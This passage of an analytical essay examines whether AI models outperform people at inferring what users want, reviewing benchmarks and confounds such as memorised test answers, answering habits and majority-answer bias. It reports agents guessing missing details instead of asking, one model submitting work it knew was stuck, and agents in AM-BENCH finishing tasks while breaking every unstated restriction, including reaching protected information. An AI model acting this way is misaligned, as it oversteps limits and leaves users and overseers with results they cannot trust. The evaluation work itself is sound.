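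There may also be no single answer. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. Ruth might endorse the pass after an hour with her accountant and the pool after an hour with her doctor. An evaluator could test this by giving people the same facts in different orders, or from different advisers, and asking them again some weeks later. If most people reached the same conclusion each time, that conclusion would be a reasonable reference answer for the fourth standard. If their conclusions depended on whom they had talked to last, a system's score would mainly reflect which adviser it agreed with.

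## When a model outscores people at inferring intent, what explains it?

When a model matches an evaluation's reference answers more often than people do, and everyone accepts those answers, the model may be better at working out what others want. But it may instead have a habit of answering in a way that suits the test, remember the answers from its training data, guess correctly, or give everyone what most people want. Several of these explanations can each account for part of the same score.

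### Better inference

A system that infers intent better than people do either notices evidence they miss or weighs the same evidence more accurately. To show that a system does either, a study has to give it and the people the same evidence.

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) introduced the Instruction Inference Task, set in a grid game. A simulated player wants one of several gems behind coloured doors. After the player moves around and makes a request, a helper has to work out which gem the player wants and which keys to fetch. In one scenario, the player stops beside a red door and asks for a red key, but a second red door also blocks the way to the gem, so the helper should bring two keys. Twelve of the 20 scenarios use incomplete or ambiguous requests like this one.

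Fifty-two students with scientific or technical backgrounds each played the helper in ten scenarios.

| Helper | Instructions | Goal identified |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Rules and two worked problems | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as the students | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Seven worked examples and extra rules | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nearly the same as the students | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Seven worked examples and extra rules | 80% |

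Saad and colleagues report that GPT-4o beat the students by 5.74% in relative terms. The absolute difference is 4.6 percentage points, less than one scenario in 20, and it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.82). When GPT-4o had nearly the same instructions as the students, it scored 30 points below them. The higher-scoring prompt added rules telling it to infer the desired gem from the player's movements and words, which is most of what the task is meant to measure. Saad and colleagues chose those rules and the number of examples by trying different prompts, and the students had no such help.

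In every scenario, more than half of the students who attempted it identified the goal, so a majority vote would have been right all 20 times. The lowest share was 56%, for a scenario with two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. GPT-4o's small lead therefore came from individual students' slips.

A fairer test would give people the seven examples and the extra rules, then compare their performance with a model's on new scenarios. Another way to equalise the evidence is to have models rank products based on people's conversations, as Dai and colleagues did in their replay.

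#### A benchmark on which models do badly

*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) seems to show the opposite result, that people outscored models. It turned 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about intent, such as what a bank's customer wants or why a researcher cites a paper. The best models scored 59.7% on the full set of 12,909 questions and 24.7% on a hard set of 470. Estimated human scores were 81.1% and 83.3%. On the hard set, 17 of the 20 models did worse than random guessing, which would score about 15%.

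How the hard set was chosen explains much of this. Yin and colleagues kept only questions that all 11 open-source models had got wrong on their first run, then balanced the set across subjects. Those 11 models were bound to do badly, and they make up most of the 17 that scored below chance. The other nine models weren't used to select questions, but they probably share many of the same weaknesses.

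Choosing questions that models get wrong also selects for questions with faulty reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and every model is marked wrong on 45 of those 50 questions and on 95 of the other 950. A hard set made up of these 140 questions would have wrong reference answers for 32% of them, compared with 5% of the full set. Someone who understood every question perfectly would score only about 68% on the hard set.

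Yin and colleagues estimated the human score on the 470 questions without having anyone answer them. They took published scores for the source datasets, usually measures of agreement, and weighted each by the number of questions from that dataset. They had no score for 29 of the 49 datasets. They counted a kappa of 0.755 as 75.5% accuracy and gave a dataset labelled by one expert a score of 100%. Another dataset's "human" score is the accuracy of a model. The method doesn't adjust for how hard the chosen questions are, which is why the estimated human score is higher on the hard set than on the full one. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is an imperfect substitute for testing people.

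A model could probably exceed the human estimate without understanding people much better. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on other questions from the same datasets, its score on the full set rose from 38% to 70.5%, well above the best large model. They also trained versions of the model with one subject left out at a time. On questions about the intent behind empathetic replies, the score rose by 50 points when the training included that subject and by one point when it didn't. Some skill carried over, and the score on one group of general questions rose by 24 points. But much of the improvement seems to have come from learning how each dataset uses its labels, as with the emotion labels that embedding models learned.

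*IntentGrasp* doesn't establish that people are far ahead of models at inferring intent, nor does the Instruction Inference Task establish that a model is ahead of people. People could answer the 470 questions in a few days, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### An answering habit that suits the test

If most of the correct answers in a test are the same, a system can score well by usually giving that answer. The classic test for spotting a faux pas, or social blunder, has this weakness. In a story, a guest might call a cake dry without realising that the host baked it, and the person taking the test has to say whether the guest knew. A blunder of this kind depends on the speaker not knowing, so the correct answer is always no.

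Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that Meta's LLaMA-2 beat people on a test of recognizing faux pas. They then varied the stories so that the speaker's ignorance was no longer always the best explanation, and LLaMA-2's lead disappeared. The model seems to have tended to say that people didn't know things, whatever the story. A system that always says the speaker didn't know scores 100% when every speaker is ignorant and 50% when half of them know.

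GPT-4, by contrast, tended not to commit to an answer without explicit evidence. This made it do badly on the original questions, but it did well when asked which explanation was more likely. Answering habits can therefore lower a model's score relative to people's as well as raise it.

These results cover models from 2023. Later models have answering habits too, though not necessarily the same ones. In the Instruction Inference Task, the models also had to say whether each request was clear or unclear. With the shorter instructions, GPT-4o recognised all 12 unclear requests, but its published precision of 60% implies that it also called the 8 clear requests unclear, so it was right on only 60% of the 20 requests. With the longer instructions, it called 17 requests unclear and classified 15 of the 20 correctly. It would have scored perfectly both times on a test made up only of unclear requests.

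Researchers can expose a habit by including matching cases with the opposite answer, such as a guest who watched the host bake the cake. The score should then count only pairs in which both answers are right. People need to take the altered test too. Saad and colleagues note that Strachan's team found people failing altered versions of a different test, of false beliefs, so a drop in a model's score means little if people's scores also drop.

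### Answers the model has already seen

A model that saw the answers during training can supply details that nobody could work out from the request. This is a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The tests come from the change the project's developers made, so they reflect what those developers wanted, including things the description leaves out.

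OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details of how the developers had written the fix. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
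- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- Another 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure comes from problems o3 struggled with, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so if nobody could solve them from the description alone, the information ceiling is at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so a much higher score would suggest that a model had information from outside the description.

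There is direct evidence that some models already knew details of the problems from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description.

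A programmer who had never seen the project might understand the request perfectly but fail because the hidden tests require a name the request doesn't give. If a model passed, it would seem to have superhuman insight into what the developers wanted. An evaluator could check for memorization by changing the required name in the tests. A model that had memorized the old name would then fail, while the programmer's result would not change. New, unpublished problems are a more thorough remedy, but they take a lot of work to write.

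#### Knowing what someone wants before they have said it

A system can also benefit from accidental patterns in a dataset without remembering any particular answer. Hrycyk, Zarcone and Hahn (2021), in *Not So Fast, Classifier*, looked for such patterns by showing people and a trained classifier truncated requests to a voice assistant. Both had to choose the final intent from 37 options or say that none applied. People's most common answer was right for 66.4% of the truncated requests, compared with 56.4% for the classifier.

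The classifier named the correct intent for eight fragments where most people did not, including "tell my", "i have to" and "on the", which could begin almost any request. Hrycyk and colleagues argue that success on such fragments is a sign of artefacts, meaning patterns that exist only because of how the data was assembled. In another dataset, for example, "I want to hear" appears only in requests for music, although a real person might want to hear the news.

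The classifier's eight successes are weak evidence by themselves. People's most common answer was wrong for about 140 of the 417 fragments, and random guessing among 38 answers would get about four of those right. So about half of the eight successes could be luck.

Early recognition can also be legitimate, provided the pattern behind it holds outside the dataset. Everyone who saw "how's the" correctly chose the weather, because people often ask voice assistants about it. An evaluator can test a pattern by collecting requests from new people and cutting them short in the same way. If the classifier's advantage on "tell my" came from an artefact, it should disappear on the new requests.

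### Guessing where it should have asked

When a request leaves something out, an assistant can ask about it or guess. If a test grades only the finished work, an assistant that guesses correctly gets the same mark as one that asks a good question. Dai and colleagues separated "lucky correct" answers from confident ones for this reason, but most scores combine them.

Suppose 70% of clients who ask for "the sales report" want a spreadsheet and 30% want a PDF. One agent never asks which format they want, always makes a spreadsheet and never gets a figure wrong. Another always asks but gets figures wrong in 30% of its reports. Both satisfy 70% of clients. Better arithmetic could raise the second agent's score to 100% but wouldn't help the first. If the benchmark's reference answer were always a spreadsheet, the first agent would score 100% without asking.

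#### Tasks that can't be done without asking

Models can rarely pass HiL-Bench tasks by lucky guessing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues had people remove or obscure three to five important details in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. One task asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how quick a stop has to be. The agent can send questions to a simulated colleague, who supplies a detail only if a question asks for it. Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and usually passed it with all the details.

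They also score the questions. *Recall* is the share of missing details that the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that are relevant. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to find four of five missing details, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

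The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database: all details given | Database: had to ask | Software: all details given | Software: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had the details, but they often didn't get the ones that were missing. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the missing details in the database tasks and usually carried on with a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of those details, but it sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

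Newer models do much better. In December 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-5.4 at 9.7. The measure isn't labelled, but the scores are probably pass rates, because GPT-5.4's score is close to its average pass rate in the paper and far below its Ask-F1. The conditions may also have changed, since Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard but averaged about 24 in the paper. Even so, a rise from about 10 to nearly 80 is too large to dismiss. If these are pass rates, the best models must now be asking most of the necessary questions, because the tasks are almost impossible without asking them.

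Asking also helps with ordinary software requests. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed information from SWE-bench Verified problems and tested whether models could detect the gap, ask a useful question and use the answer. Interaction improved performance by up to 74% compared with working alone. If answers leaked into a model's training data, the model may be able to fill in the missing details without asking, which would make asking look less valuable than it is.

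#### How often do agents guess right?

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, has a fictional user with 3,051 recorded events across 26 apps, and 130 requests that leave out details. For example, if the request is "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from past bookings but has to ask about the time and the number of people. Ning and colleagues labelled every missing detail as either inferable or ask-only.

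| Agent | Ask-only details it asked about | Ask-only details it got right | Whole tasks it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.6% | 21.1% | 30.0% |

Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the details that only the user knew, yet it got 39% of them right. Much of the difference must come from guesses. The gap is only a rough measure because the two columns use different kinds of average, but every agent in the table got more of these details right than it had asked about. This happened even though Ning and colleagues tried to choose answers that differed from the apps' default settings. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got exactly the same share of whole tasks right, although Gemini asked about roughly 50% more details.

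Agents were good at operating the phone. Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions, so it would have scored highly on a test that checked only whether it had made a booking. Some errors came from guesses the agent knew it was making. In others, the agent never noticed there was a decision to make and booked a trip for the dates the app had already filled in.

Agents did better when they were told to look for missing details before starting. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 85% of the details it could only learn by asking, up from 26%, and the share of tasks it got right rose from 39% to 54%. But it also asked nearly six times as many questions, and more than half of its requests for information were unnecessary or repeated.

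#### Finishing the job and breaking the rules

A missing detail may also be a restriction. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote versions in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions. They made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the original restrictions.

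| What the request left out | Finished | Finished and obeyed the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished slightly more tasks than when they had full instructions, but every finished run broke a restriction. An evaluator who checked only the finished work would have seen no problem.

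A careful person who came across confidential files while preparing a schedule might ask before opening them, even if nobody had mentioned a rule against it. The agents rarely asked for clarification, doing so in about one run in ten in three of the four harnesses and about one in four in the other. The zero does depend on the design, since Huang and colleagues gave agents tools that could reach protected information, and it may seem unfair to penalise an agent for breaking an unstated rule.

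Those requests got no reply, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask could fail the task. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every request had produced full instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. The agents seem to have noticed much more often that they lacked a goal than that they lacked permission.

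These benchmarks compare agents with one another, so they don't show whether people would have asked more questions. But their approach can be used to detect guessing in a comparison with people. An evaluator can write two versions of a task with identical requests and different hidden answers, much as AmbiBench used sentences that fitted two rules. An agent that never asks can't tell the versions apart, so it will average 50% however it guesses between the two answers.

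### Giving everyone the commonest want

A system can also outscore people by ignoring individual differences. Suppose 80% of a shop's customers mean cow's milk when they order "milk" and 20% mean oat milk. An automatic system that brings everyone cow's milk is right 80% of the time, while a human assistant who tries to judge each customer is right 75% of the time with both groups.

| Who chooses | Cow's milk customers | Oat milk customers | All customers |
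|---|---|---|---|
| System that always brings cow's milk | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Human assistant | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The system scores five points higher than the human assistant overall, but it gets every oat milk order wrong. The assistant makes more mistakes, but they are spread across oat milk customers and everyone else. Over ten orders, an oat milk customer would get the wrong milk two or three times from the assistant and ten times from the system. If the two groups of customers are weighted equally, the assistant scores 75% and the system 50%.

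Even a system that uses evidence about individuals may ignore it when the evidence points to a minority. Suppose 60% of oat milk customers have a vegan cookbook in their order history, compared with 10% of the others. Among customers with the cookbook, the chance of wanting oat milk is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

The system should bring them oat milk. It would then be right for 60% of oat milk customers and 90% of the others, raising its overall score from 80% to 84%. That four-point rise would matter a great deal to the oat milk customers, who are in the minority.

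Now suppose only 30% of oat milk customers have the cookbook. It is still three times as common among them as among cow's milk customers, but the chance that someone with the cookbook wants oat milk is only 43%. A system that maximises its overall score will bring everyone cow's milk, just as it would with no evidence. When the minority is 20% of customers, a clue has to be more than four times (0.8 / 0.2) as common among them as among the majority to change the choice. If the minority were 5%, the clue would have to be more than 19 times as common. The system could avoid the problem by asking customers with the cookbook which milk they want.

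There is some evidence of this in real models. The model that Park and colleagues tested gave mostly typical survey answers when it knew only a person's demographics, and the *iPrefBench* results show something similar for one person's habits. In 11 tasks, the user asked for something that contradicted their usual habits, such as a premium ride when they normally took cheap ones. In 10 others, their habits had recently changed, for example from window seats to aisle seats. On both kinds of task, agents made worse choices for the user than on the whole benchmark, but carried out actions about as well as usual. They asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to have responded more readily to a visible obstacle than to signs that the user wanted something different. These sets of tasks are small and may have been harder in other ways.

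All 130 tasks concern the same fictional user, so *iPrefBench* can't show whether agents serve people with unusual preferences worse than others. To find out, an evaluator would need many users and separate scores for those whose answer isn't the most common. The evaluator should also report the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer, because such a rule predicted several of patients' treatment choices better than surrogates did.

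### When superhuman inference would be real and useful

A model can read thousands of past events before it answers, while people get tired, forget what someone told them last month and rarely read all the available records. In *iPrefBench*, giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events from the user's history raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%. Claude Opus 5, which had the full history, got 76% of them right. A new human assistant would need hours to read the same history.

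Models can also learn to ask better questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench, rewarding it for relevant questions, and its Ask-F1 on new database tasks rose from 18% to 46%. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had probably learned more than a few stock questions.

A system that often infers intent correctly may become too willing to infer when it should ask. As Qwen3.8-27B received more of the user's history, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of details it asked about among those it could learn only by asking also fell, from 34% to 21%.

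A convincing test would use real errands from many people, including some with unusual preferences. A model and an experienced human assistant would get the same records, instructions and chance to ask questions. The errands would be new, so that no model could have seen the answers. The people who requested them would judge the results on delivery and again some weeks later, on reflection. If the model did better for people with both common and unusual preferences, without asking many more questions, we could reasonably conclude that it was better than the assistant at working out what people want.

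Whether such a system should act on its inferences would still depend on the cost of being wrong. If p is the chance that it has understood correctly, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of a question

Suppose answering a question takes ten seconds and settles the matter. If ordering the wrong milk wastes two minutes, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than about 92% sure. If booking a flight on the wrong date wastes five hours, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.9% sure. An assistant that is 95% sure in both cases should order the milk without asking but check the flight date, even if the best human assistant would have been only 80% sure.
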